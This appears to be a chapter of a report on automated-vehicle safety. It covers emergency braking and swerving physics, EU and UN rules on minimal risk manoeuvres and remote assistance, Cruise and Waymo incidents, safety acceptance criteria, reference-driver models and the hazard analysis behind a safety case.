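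| Phase | Time | Distance | Speed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.3 s | 4.2 m | 50 km/h |
| Decision | 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 50 km/h |
| Brake build-up | 0.3 s | 4.1 m | 47 km/h |
| Full braking | 2.2 s | 14.1 m | 0 |
| Whole stop | 2.9 s | about 24 m | 0 |

A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard needs 39 metres.

The car loses much of its speed in the last few metres of braking, and is still doing 28 km/h five metres before it stops. A car that would have stopped just short of a pedestrian therefore hits them at about 15 km/h if it starts braking a tenth of a second later.

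### What the EU requires

The European Commission, like UN Regulation No. 157, requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes fully, except after a cut-in. At speeds up to 60 km/h in town or on rural roads, the car must also avoid hitting pedestrians who cross in full view at up to 5 km/h and cyclists who do so at up to 15 km/h.

At 60 km/h, a car with the brakes the Commission assumes has to respond 1.64 seconds before it would reach the person's path. At these crossing speeds, a pedestrian covers 2.3 metres in that time and a cyclist 6.8 metres. If the middle of a car 2 metres wide would hit them, the pedestrian is still 1.3 metres outside the car's path when it has to respond, and the cyclist is 5.8 metres outside it. The pedestrian may still be on the pavement and about to stop at the kerb. The car therefore has to brake for some people who were never going to step out, or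 approach them more slowly.

If parked vehicles or other objects hid the pedestrian or cyclist, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. With the assumed brakes, this takes about 1.2 seconds from any speed. The benefit depends on the car's initial speed, because slowing from 60 to 40 km/h removes 56% of its kinetic energy, while slowing from 30 to 10 km/h removes 89%.

Requiring a fixed reduction in speed can also penalize cautious cars. The Waymo car in Santa Monica slowed by about 18 km/h and hit the girl at just under 10 km/h. Read literally, the EU rule would probably fail that car but pass one that arrived at 60 km/h and hit her at 40 km/h. A limit on impact speed would avoid this.

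The rules are stricter in car parks. In March 2026 the European Commission added requirements for automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself. The car must avoid every collision with anything that cuts in, crosses or lies in its path ahead. It can do this because it drives at no more than 30 km/h, and often much slower. At 10 km/h it can stop in 1.3 metres after detecting an obstacle.

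Inspectors test the parking system by placing an object round bends and at the bottom of ramps. The object is the size of the smallest road user that the system can detect. The manufacturer specifies that size, so the approval authority should check that it is no larger than a crawling toddler.

### When swerving beats braking

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, but the distance a car needs to swerve grows only in proportion to speed. Moving w metres sideways with a sideways acceleration of a m/s² takes √(2w/a) seconds. For 1.5 metres at 5 m/s², that is 0.77 seconds. The table adds a quarter of a second to each manoeuvre for the car to respond.

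| Speed | Distance to stop at 6 m/s² | Distance to swerve by 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7.9 m | 8.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 19.5 m | 14.2 m |
| 80 km/h | 46.7 m | 22.8 m |
| 108 km/h | 82.5 m | 30.7 m |

Above about 33 km/h, swerving needs less road than braking. On a slippery surface this threshold is lower, because halving the grip doubles the braking distance but makes the swerve only about 40% longer.

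Braking is safer than swerving if something goes wrong. Suppose a pedestrian appears 14.2 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. If the car brakes, it hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. If it swerves, it just misses, but if the pedestrian steps the same way, it hits them at nearly 50 km/h. Swerving also requires clear space, and there may be a cyclist beside the car.

The sensible default is to brake at once and steer only if the car has already detected that the space beside it is empty. Swerving makes sense for cargo lying on a motorway, because the cargo will not move and, at that speed, swerving takes over 50 metres less than stopping. The case for swerving is poor when a child is in a street of parked cars, because the child may move and swerving saves less distance at lower speeds.

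### Braking for nothing

The car must also avoid braking for things that aren't real obstacles, such as a reflection or a plastic bag. Software that checks for obstacles ten times a second and gives one false alarm per million checks would cause an unnecessary emergency stop about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make more than 1,000 of these stops daily.

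Hard braking mainly endangers whoever is behind. If a car doing 50 km/h brakes at 6 m/s², a driver one second behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard will hit it while going 32 km/h faster.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several detections in a row, but at 50 km/h the car travels another 1.4 metres during each extra check, and the same reflection may cause a false detection in every image. Checking against radar or a laser scanner works better because it is less likely to produce the same error at the same moment. The car can also start braking lightly before the detection is confirmed, which does little harm if the obstacle turns out to be a bag.

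### No ranking of lives

The EU bans weighing lives by personal characteristics, so a car must not hit an old person to spare a young one. It should still consider how vulnerable road users are. It may therefore scrape a parked van to avoid a cyclist, because the van's bodywork and the passengers' seat belts offer protection that the cyclist lacks. The regulation does not specify whether a car may consider the number of people at risk, which is not a personal characteristic.

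The ban should not stop software from recognising children. A child is more likely than an adult to run into the road, and slowing down for that reason protects the child without ranking anyone's life. Designers can comply by using age to predict movement but not to choose whom to hit. That choice should arise very rarely, because braking in a straight line usually reduces the danger to everyone.

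### Ending the trip

When a car cannot continue, it performs a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. This ends in a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons for such a manoeuvre, including a lost radio connection, flash ice, software errors and passengers who interfere with the driving. The EU also requires the car to let passengers request such a stop.

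The car must aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² and stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. It may brake harder if it has a severe fault. At 4 m/s² it needs 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 112 metres from 108 km/h, not counting the distance travelled during its response time. With this gentler braking, the driver one second behind in the earlier example stops with about a metre to spare.

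The simplest manoeuvres need little or no steering. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements for a straight stop and for a stop within the lane. A straight stop is a last resort on a bend because the car leaves its original path. On a bend with a 100-metre radius, a car braking in a straight line from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² stops 2.9 metres off that path, almost a full lane width.

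Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe simulations in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under their assumptions about braking and the following driver's reaction time, this response was unsafe. They argue that a car that stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre.

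### In lane, on the shoulder or further on

Stopping in a motorway lane is usually the worst option, because every driver approaching from behind has to notice the car in time. At 108 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop. A hard shoulder is much safer, and the next exit or a car park is safer still if the car can get there. In town, where traffic is slower and drivers expect stopped vehicles, an in-lane stop is less dangerous but still blocks the road.

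The right choice also depends on what has failed. A car with a weak battery might be able to drive another kilometre at low speed, but a car that has lost its forward sensors should not try to cross two lanes to reach the shoulder. Kröger and Brettin warn that moving a damaged car can make things worse, because it may swerve into a faster lane or surprise drivers who expect it to stay still.

A manufacturer could call any stop "minimal risk" by arguing that its car could do no better. A 2022 essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society proposes to prevent this by separating the *attainable* condition, the best the car can do in its present state, from the *expected* condition, the best a working driving system could do with the same vehicle on the same road.

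If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be physically unable to reach the shoulder. Stopping in the lane is then the expected outcome as well as the attainable one, as it is when a blizzard blocks a narrow road. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors and the car stops in its lane because it cannot detect a path to the shoulder, the driving system has failed, since the car could still move and the shoulder was free.

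This test is useful for regulators because a manufacturer cannot lower the standard by leaving out a backup sensor. But according to the essay, the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake motor, for instance, could belong to either.

Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, argue for a hierarchy of stopping conditions to suit different degrees of damage. According to Kröger and Brettin's account of that work, whether a condition is acceptable depends on how often cars stop, how dangerous the position is and how quickly someone resolves the situation. For example, a fleet that stops in traffic once every 100 hours for two minutes has the same exposure as one that stops once every 1,000 hours for twenty minutes.

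Kröger and Brettin suggest leaving a road out of the car's design domain if it has nowhere acceptable to stop, even when the car can drive it well. A long bridge without a shoulder might be an example. Companies would lose some useful routes, but otherwise they would find out about the problem when a car broke down there.

### Backup brakes and steering

If the power assistance fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still brake and steer by pushing harder on the pedal and turning the wheel with more force. A car with nobody at the controls needs a second way to brake and steer, with its own power supply and computer.

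The backup may be weaker, so the regulation requires the car to plan its stop around its remaining performance. If the backup brakes supply only 3 m/s², the braking distance from 50 km/h is 32 metres, compared with 16 metres at 6 m/s². The car should also stop soon after switching to them, because another fault could leave it with no brakes.

Two identical systems can fail together from a single cause, such as a software error or water in a shared connector. Suppose each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that disables both systems, the chance is about 1 in 10 million, a thousand times higher. Kröger and Brettin therefore recommend backups of a different design, citing the nuclear industry's experience that adding more of the same component isn't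 enough.

### Help from a remote operator

Companies use "remote" for two different jobs. In *remote assistance*, a person gives the car information or advice, for example by confirming a route round an obstacle, while the car does the driving. In *remote driving*, a person steers and brakes from a distance. For fully automated vehicles, the EU allows only remote assistance. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator may ask the stationary car to move to a better place nearby, at no more than 6 km/h.

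The low speed makes communication delays less dangerous. If an operator's command to stop arrives half a second late, the car travels an extra 0.8 metres at 6 km/h, compared with 7 metres at 50 km/h.

Remote help is riskiest in situations the car cannot handle alone. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that reaches roadworks it cannot handle and calls an operator to guide it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and the car is outside the conditions in which its own software can stop it safely. They propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated system on the car can complete a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection. This is better than relying on good network coverage, which nobody can guarantee.

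The operator's job is also difficult. Kröger and Brettin describe operators who may watch several vehicles for hours with little to do, then suddenly have to understand an unfamiliar situation through cameras that may have failed. Mistakes are likely. In Austin, a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus was not showing its stop signals.

In its methodological guide, the French transport ministry says that if a system relies on remote intervention to operate safely, its safety demonstration must cover that intervention (DGITM, 2024). By contrast, the working group that drafted the UN's new rules listed remote assistance in May 2026 among the subjects that the original versions do not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

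### Setting off again

Kröger and Brettin note that the EU lets a car set off again based on its own checks, while ISO's standard always requires human involvement. They found no detailed guidance in laws or standards on how a car should rejoin traffic, or on what should happen if it can drive but has lost one of its backups.

Rejoining traffic can be more dangerous than staying stopped, even for a car with no faults. Suppose the car stopped on a motorway shoulder during a downpour and the rain has now ended. Accelerating at 2 m/s², it needs 15 seconds to reach 108 km/h, and a vehicle already at that speed gains 225 metres on it in that time. A two-second following distance adds 60 metres, so the car needs a gap of 285 metres in the traffic. If it can build up speed along the shoulder first, a shorter gap is enough. Otherwise it may be better to wait for quieter traffic or a recovery vehicle.

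The valet parking rules avoid some unnecessary stops. If a brief error in the position estimate makes a car appear to have left its permitted area, the car may continue as soon as it confirms that it is still inside.

### From "minimal" to "mitigated" risk

The new UN rules use the term *mitigated risk condition*. In May 2026, the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" suggests only that the car has reduced the risk, whereas "minimal" suggests that no safer outcome was possible, which is hard to prove and, as the Stanford essay shows, depends on which outcomes are compared.

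The rules also differ in what they require. Under the EU's rules, the car must stop in the safest possible place. The UN's requirements establish when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state must be, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the proposed guidance, the car is expected to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. Possible examples are stopping in the lane, on the shoulder, beyond a highway exit or in the nearest parking spot.

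This flexibility suits vehicles as different as a city shuttle and a motorway lorry, but it can hide unsafe stops. In an April 2026 proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE observes that manufacturers have to report a failure to reach the condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic on the way there. A car that stops across a fire station's exit would therefore count as a success. To learn from such stops, regulators will need to define an unsafe location and collect reports of stops there.

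### Pulling over with a pedestrian underneath

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to roughly 7 mph (11 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

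Cruise explained in its recall report to NHTSA that November that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to move out of traffic. Moving is reasonable after a minor side collision, but the software had no adequate safeguard for a person trapped underneath. The car should have stayed where it was until it or someone else had located the pedestrian.

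Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay stopped after this kind of collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The EU text does not clearly rule out the same mistake. After an accident, it requires a car to aim to stop and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. It requires confirmation of the car's safe state only before normal operation resumes, so a designer could read it as allowing the car to pull over before that confirmation. An explicit ban on moving after contact with a person would be safer, with an exception for immediate dangers such as a fire or an approaching train.

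### Stopped at dark traffic lights

When a power cut disabled San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, some Waymo cars blocked streets while they waited for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars were already programmed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, and Waymo said afterwards that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But they sometimes sent a confirmation request to remote staff first, and so many requests arrived at once that some took a long time to answer.

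This can happen quickly. If 50 operators each answer two requests a minute, together they can handle 100 a minute. If 300 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 200 a minute, and after ten minutes a car at the back would wait another twenty.

The faulty rule was therefore the one that made cars request confirmation, which Waymo said it had introduced as an early precaution when it had fewer cars. The company said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, and would improve its emergency procedures. Each request for confirmation should also have a time limit, after which the car either crosses cautiously on its own or moves out of the junction.

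### In the way of emergency crews

A stopped robotaxi can also keep an ambulance from reaching a patient. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas is introducing licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight after robotaxis blocked first responders. Tsipursky's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) recounts that NHTSA warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. Later that month, the agency said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles.

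There was no reliable way to get a stopped car moving when an emergency worker needed the space. A human driver who has pulled up in front of a fire engine sees the problem and moves, but an autonomous car designed to treat stopping as the safest response when it cannot interpret a scene may stay put. Flashing lights and people in the road may make the scene even harder for it to interpret.

A car can clear the way quickly even at the EU's limit of 6 km/h, which moves it 20 metres in 12 seconds, so most of the delay comes from recognising the request and getting permission. The EU also lets manufacturers provide manual control, including a remote control for use within 10 metres and in sight of the car. A fire crew could use a similar control, provided that the manufacturer prevented thieves and pranksters from using it.

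Tsipursky argues that regulators should define what a remote helper may authorise, require a record of each action, and know how quickly they can withdraw that authority. Those limits are sensible, but they should not slow a helper trying to move a car out of an ambulance's way. The Texas response plans would be more useful if they included a maximum time for clearing a blocked road, which fire crews could test in a drill.

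## How safe is safe enough

Even a car that follows every rule described so far will sometimes crash, because other people make mistakes and sensors have limits. Manufacturers and regulators therefore need *acceptance criteria*, which set how much remaining risk they will accept before a car goes on the road.

### Four targets

The easiest target to meet is that autonomous cars cause less harm than average human drivers, which engineers call a *positive risk balance*. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted this target in 2017, and researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have argued for allowing autonomous cars on the road once they are somewhat safer than the average driver.

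The UN and Britain compare the car with a competent and careful driver rather than an average one. This is a higher standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose such drivers cover a tenth of all miles and cause half of all deaths. If the overall rate is 1 death per 100 million miles, the rate for everyone else is about 0.56. A self-driving car with a rate of 0.8 would be safer than the average driver but much less safe than a careful one.

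British health and safety law requires employers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and some engineers apply the same principle to self-driving cars. Under this principle, a manufacturer must add a safety measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. If an extra camera costs £100 and fitting it to 50,000 cars would prevent two deaths, preventing each death costs £2.5 million, and a company would struggle to justify leaving the camera out. On its own, the principle would allow a dangerous car if making it safer cost too much, so regulators usually combine it with an upper limit on risk.

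A fixed numerical limit is the simplest safety criterion to state. One used for European railways, *minimum endogenous mortality*, lets any one technology add at most 1 death per 100,000 people a year. That is a twentieth of the death rate in the age group least likely to die, which is about 2 in 10,000 a year.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that each of these targets needs a baseline to compare the car with. The baseline might be accident statistics for the market, the safety record of an established system, or an estimate of what further measures could achieve. A manufacturer that can choose its baseline can make its target much easier to meet.

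### How the rules word it

The UN rules require an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). In the rules, this is a "general concept" with no number attached. The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a meeting record in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Each manufacturer therefore has to work out what the standard means for its own car and persuade the approval authority.

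The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. By that definition alone, a car could pass by matching ordinary human driving. But manufacturers must also take into account data on competently and carefully driven vehicles and the state of the art in technology, and a footnote suggests a numerical limit. The EU text uses all four targets but does not rank them. If a shuttle is safer than the average bus but less safe than a carefully driven one, the result may depend on which comparison the authority emphasises.

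Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and should make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. A fleet could achieve the first aim and miss the second, for example if careful robotaxis mostly replaced train journeys and added traffic.

The Act allows a standard "equivalent to, or higher than" that of a careful driver. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Consultation* (June 2026) proposed the "equivalent" standard. It argued that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that setting a standard above the UN's would delay the cars and their benefits. It also rejected a numerical target because early fleets will be too small to show whether they have met one.

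People have disagreed for years about how safe self-driving cars should be. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash, or safer than the average driver. All respondents wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer, and some thought all three standards were too low.

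### One death in ten million hours

The footnote in the EU regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours, as an indicative overall criterion for bringing automated driving systems to market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to an absence of unreasonable risk. The European Commission left the footnote unchanged when it amended the regulation in March 2026.

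Official American figures are in deaths per mile, so comparing them with a rate per hour requires an average speed. At 30 mph, ten million hours of driving covers 300 million miles.

1 death ÷ 300 million miles ≈ 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles

*US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports NHTSA's estimate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, the latest official US rate. The EU rate is about a third of that. Full-year rates can be higher than first-half rates. In 2025, the US rate was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the whole year, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026).

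For a fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day at an average of 30 mph, the EU limit amounts to one death every eleven months. At the US rate, there would be one about every three and a half months.

The comparison changes with speed, because a slow car covers fewer miles in each hour.

| Average speed | EU figure, in deaths per 100 million miles | Compared with the US rate of 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
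| 10 mph | 1.00 | 98% |
| 20 mph | 0.50 | 49% |
| 30 mph | 0.33 | 33% |
| 60 mph | 0.17 | 16% |

A city shuttle averaging 10 mph could therefore meet the EU figure while killing people at almost the same rate per mile as American traffic, which would be a poor result for a slow vehicle. Deaths per mile is the better measure for a service that replaces existing trips, because passengers need to travel a certain distance, however long it takes.

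Death rates also depend on the type of road. Motorways usually have few deaths per mile because they separate opposing traffic and keep pedestrians out, whereas fast two-way country roads have many. If human drivers cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on the streets where a robotaxi works, and the robotaxi causes 0.7, it is 40% more dangerous than human drivers on those streets, even though its death rate is well below the national average.

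The footnote also leaves open which deaths count. For example, a speeding driver may run into the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light and die. A manufacturer that counts only deaths its system caused would exclude this death, and so report a lower rate than one that counts every death in a crash involving its cars. The US rate includes all road deaths, whoever was at fault, but it counts a death in a two-car crash once, not once for each car. An approval authority should settle these questions before it accepts any figure.

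### Reference drivers

One way to apply the careful-driver standard is to simulate a *reference driver* in the same situation as the car. If the reference driver avoids a crash, the car should too.

UN Regulation No. 157 describes two such models. In the simpler one, the driver notices a cut-in when the other vehicle has moved more than 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of about 7.6 m/s². If the other vehicle is 60 km/h slower, the earlier formula for cut-ins gives the time to collision that this driver needs:

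16.7 ÷ (2 × 7.6) + 0.4 + 0.75 + 0.3 ≈ 2.5 seconds

The EU's threshold for the same cut-in is 1.64 seconds, but it is measured from a later point, when the other vehicle is 30 centimetres into the car's lane. If that vehicle is 1.9 metres wide and moves sideways at 1 metre per second in a 3.5-metre lane, it reaches that point about 0.7 seconds after the model driver notices it. Measured from that point, the model driver needs about 1.8 seconds. The EU rule is only slightly stricter than this model at that speed difference, even though it assumes a response time of just 0.1 seconds.

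The other model brakes gently when a gap starts to look unsafe and harder as a crash becomes more likely, which is closer to how a defensive driver behaves.

Neither model matched real drivers well in simulations of 38 near-crashes involving cut-ins, taken from SHRP2, the American study of everyday driving. One model generally braked later than the real drivers had and crashed in most of the events, while the other braked much earlier. Near-crashes are a hard test because they include only drivers who avoided a crash, but a competent and careful driver should not crash in most of them. Judging self-driving cars against a model that brakes too late also excuses them for crashes that an ordinary person could have avoided, because those crashes are classed as unpreventable.

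Waymo built a more demanding reference driver called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". This imaginary driver is never drunk, tired or distracted. Its response time is shorter when events quickly contradict what a driver would expect. The British consultation suggests that such an ideal driver may resemble a careful and competent one under some definitions.

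In a 2022 study, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. In simulations of the crashes where one driver had to respond to another's mistake, they replaced the responding driver first with Waymo's software and then with NIEON. The software avoided 75% of these crashes and NIEON 62.5%. By avoiding crashes or making them less severe, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%.

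The software prevented one more crash in every eight than NIEON did, in a small set that the company reconstructed and simulated itself. More surprisingly, NIEON, which models an attentive human, would have prevented most of these deaths, so beating the average driver proves much less than beating a careful one.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, because Waymo uses a newer model driver, ReD, and its cars have driven far enough for researchers to compare their crash records directly with those of human drivers. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises existing models of the reference driver, including RSS, and proposes one learned from large-scale recordings of people driving in the conditions for which the car is designed.

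Such a model would probably react more realistically than one with a few fixed delays. But it could also learn bad habits, such as following too closely. Britain's draft principles partly address this by requiring human data to represent unimpaired, undistracted drivers who obey traffic rules.

### Required behaviours

The alternative is to list what a careful driver does and check whether the car does it. Britain's driving-test agency and its vehicle approval agency have adapted the framework examiners use to assess learner drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, a much higher standard than passing a driving test.

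An inspector still needs numbers. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a method in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinions of the driving. Researchers can then find the range of values, such as following distances or cornering speeds, that the assessors considered acceptable. A driver counts as competent if these values always stay within range. Covering Europe's many driving cultures and situations would require far more sessions than researchers have held so far.

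The two approaches detect different faults. A reference driver tests whether the car reacts well once a situation is dangerous, while a list of behaviours can test whether the car should have got into that situation. In the Santa Monica collision, for example, Waymo's model driver could not show whether the car had been going too fast beforehand, but a rule for passing schools at drop-off time could. A manufacturer should use both approaches, because driving well in ordinary traffic is little evidence of how a car will handle a sudden cut-in.

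The UN working group's draft guidance would allow this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft follows a British proposal of May 2026: it gives reference drivers and required behaviours as examples, without a presumption that either is better, and manufacturers could combine them. Manufacturers would have to explain how they apply the standard and allow for national differences. According to the record of UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the guidance could be adopted in March 2027.

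### The cost of waiting

Setting a high standard can also lead to more deaths, because people keep dying in ordinary crashes while engineers improve the cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), which compared allowing self-driving cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In most of the futures they simulated, the earlier start saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

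An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026). By a rough calculation, if self-driving cars replaced a tenth of American driving and were 10% safer than human drivers, they would save about 370 lives a year, or 1,800 over five years. If they then became 90% safer, they would save 3,300 a year at the same share of driving.

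If the cars reach that level after five years whether or not they start early, starting early saves 1,800 people. If experience on the road brings the improvement forward by a year, it saves another 2,900. But if an early scandal leads regulators to ban the improved cars for a year, 3,300 more people die, which is more than the 1,800 saved by starting early.

Backlash is a real possibility, as Cruise's loss of its California permits showed. The RAND argument also assumes that the cars are known to be 10% safer before they go into wide use, which is very hard to show because fatal crashes are so rare. The argument best supports starting with a small fleet in easy conditions and expanding as evidence accumulates. It is a weak reason to excuse a known fault, because fixing one fault rarely requires keeping every car off the road for years.

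### What a good average can hide

The safety engineer Philip Koopman and others object to judging cars by average harm alone, because a car with a good average can still drive negligently. A human who runs a red light and kills someone cannot escape blame by pointing to twenty years without a crash. On this view, a company should not be able to excuse its car's negligence by pointing to a good average either.

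Waymo's school bus violations had caused no known collisions by the time of the recall, so they would barely affect a crash rate, yet any careful driver would have stopped. Comparing the car with a careful driver in each situation reveals such behaviour, which is a good reason to prefer that comparison to an average.

Self-driving cars also fail in new ways. A Cruise car pulled over with a person trapped underneath it, which few human drivers would do. A software release can also give thousands of cars the same fault at once, whereas one driver's bad habit does not spread to other drivers overnight. Millions of safe miles with the previous release are therefore weaker evidence about the new one.

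Finally, total casualties can fall while the risk to one group rises. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 70 vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians and cyclists a year, and self-driving cars would kill 30 occupants and 40 pedestrians and cyclists. Total deaths fall by 30%, but the people outside the cars, who did not choose to ride in them, are a third more likely to die. This fleet could still satisfy the EU's definition, which refers to the "overall level of risk".

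Under Britain's draft principles, autonomous vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to any group of road users. "Disproportionate" allows some increase, and perhaps it should. A ban on any increase could block a fleet that prevented 40 deaths a year because it might cause one more death among motorcyclists. But regulators should say how large an increase they would accept, and companies should report harm to each group separately. Small groups have few deaths, so an increase among them will take longer to detect.

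### What the public expects

People generally want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. In a survey in China by Peng Liu and colleagues, published in 2019, respondents would tolerate them only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. If the comparison is with average driving, that means roughly 0.2 to 0.25 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. This is somewhat stricter than the EU's figure at 30 mph.

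When an earlier British government proposed the careful-driver standard, 56% of consultation respondents were in favour and 39% were against. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard. People who answer consultations are not typical of the public, so officials also commissioned six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, where drivers and non-drivers met separately.

In the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), participants gave the standard moderate support and accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than average driving. They found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous, and described good driving as anticipating hazards or choosing a suitable speed, not as a casualty rate. Rural participants emphasised speed and limited visibility, while urban participants thought more about pedestrians.

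When participants considered particular crashes, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. This standard is much higher than the one the government proposes, because even careful drivers crash. A fleet could meet the legal standard and still lose public support after a single death that looks avoidable on video. The researchers recommend defining the standard as that of only the very best drivers, but the later consultation describes it just as higher than average. The government should resolve this difference before the first serious crash.

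Participants also wanted government, not companies, to set the standard. They trusted independent certification and real-world safety data most, and distrusted information directly from manufacturers. They expected the standard to change over time. Companies can improve their software to meet a higher standard, but older cars may lack the necessary sensors. A regulator would then have to decide whether to take those cars off the road.

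## From hazard analysis to a safety case

A manufacturer has to turn a target such as one death in ten million hours into specific requirements, including how far a camera must see. It lists what could go wrong, decides what the car must do about each hazard, builds and tests the car, and sets out the reasoning and results in a *safety case*. The process is easiest to understand by following one hazard through it.

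Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 50 km/h on a damp city street at dusk, and a cyclist in dark clothes rides out of a side street. The car starts braking 0.8 seconds after it first detects the cyclist and then slows at 4 m/s², so it needs 35 metres to stop. If it first detects the cyclist from 20 metres away, it hits them at about 40 km/h.

### The hazard and the goal

*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), which the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA wrote with three partners for Britain's transport department, is a useful model for the first steps, though it mainly concerns low-speed vehicles. The first hazard on its list is a collision with another road user, which covers the cyclist. The list also includes passengers who fall when the car brakes sharply, get caught in a door or step out into traffic after the car stops in a bad place.

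The consultancy then pairs hazardous behaviours with targets. For braking too little to avoid an obstacle, the target is to stop before the point of collision or, failing that, to hit at the lowest possible speed. The same table also lists emergency braking when no collision is imminent as hazardous, so engineers cannot solve the cyclist problem by making the car brake hard for anything that might be an obstacle.

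Above these targets are 21 safety goals. The top three are not to cause collisions, to avoid collisions, and to protect everyone in and around the vehicle. Supporting goals include adjusting speed to the conditions and driving smoothly. Driving smoothly can conflict with avoiding a collision if passengers are standing. The summary words the second goal as avoiding "foreseeable" collisions, so a manufacturer might argue that nobody could foresee a cyclist without lights, even though such cyclists are common in cities at dusk.

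HORIBA MIRA concedes that its choice of goals is somewhat arbitrary. For the cyclist, engineers could turn the goals into a measurable requirement: at 50 km/h, the car must detect any cyclist near its path from at least 40 metres away, by day and at dusk, which leaves five metres to spare.

### When a part fails

A memory fault might freeze the picture from the front camera, so that the software keeps processing an image of an empty street. Carmakers deal with such electrical and electronic faults under ISO 26262. They rate each hazard on three scales. *Severity* runs from 1 for light injuries to 3 for fatal ones. *Exposure* runs from 1 to 4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault could do harm. *Controllability* runs from 1 to 3 and measures how hard it would be for a driver to prevent the harm. Each scale also has a zero for negligible cases.

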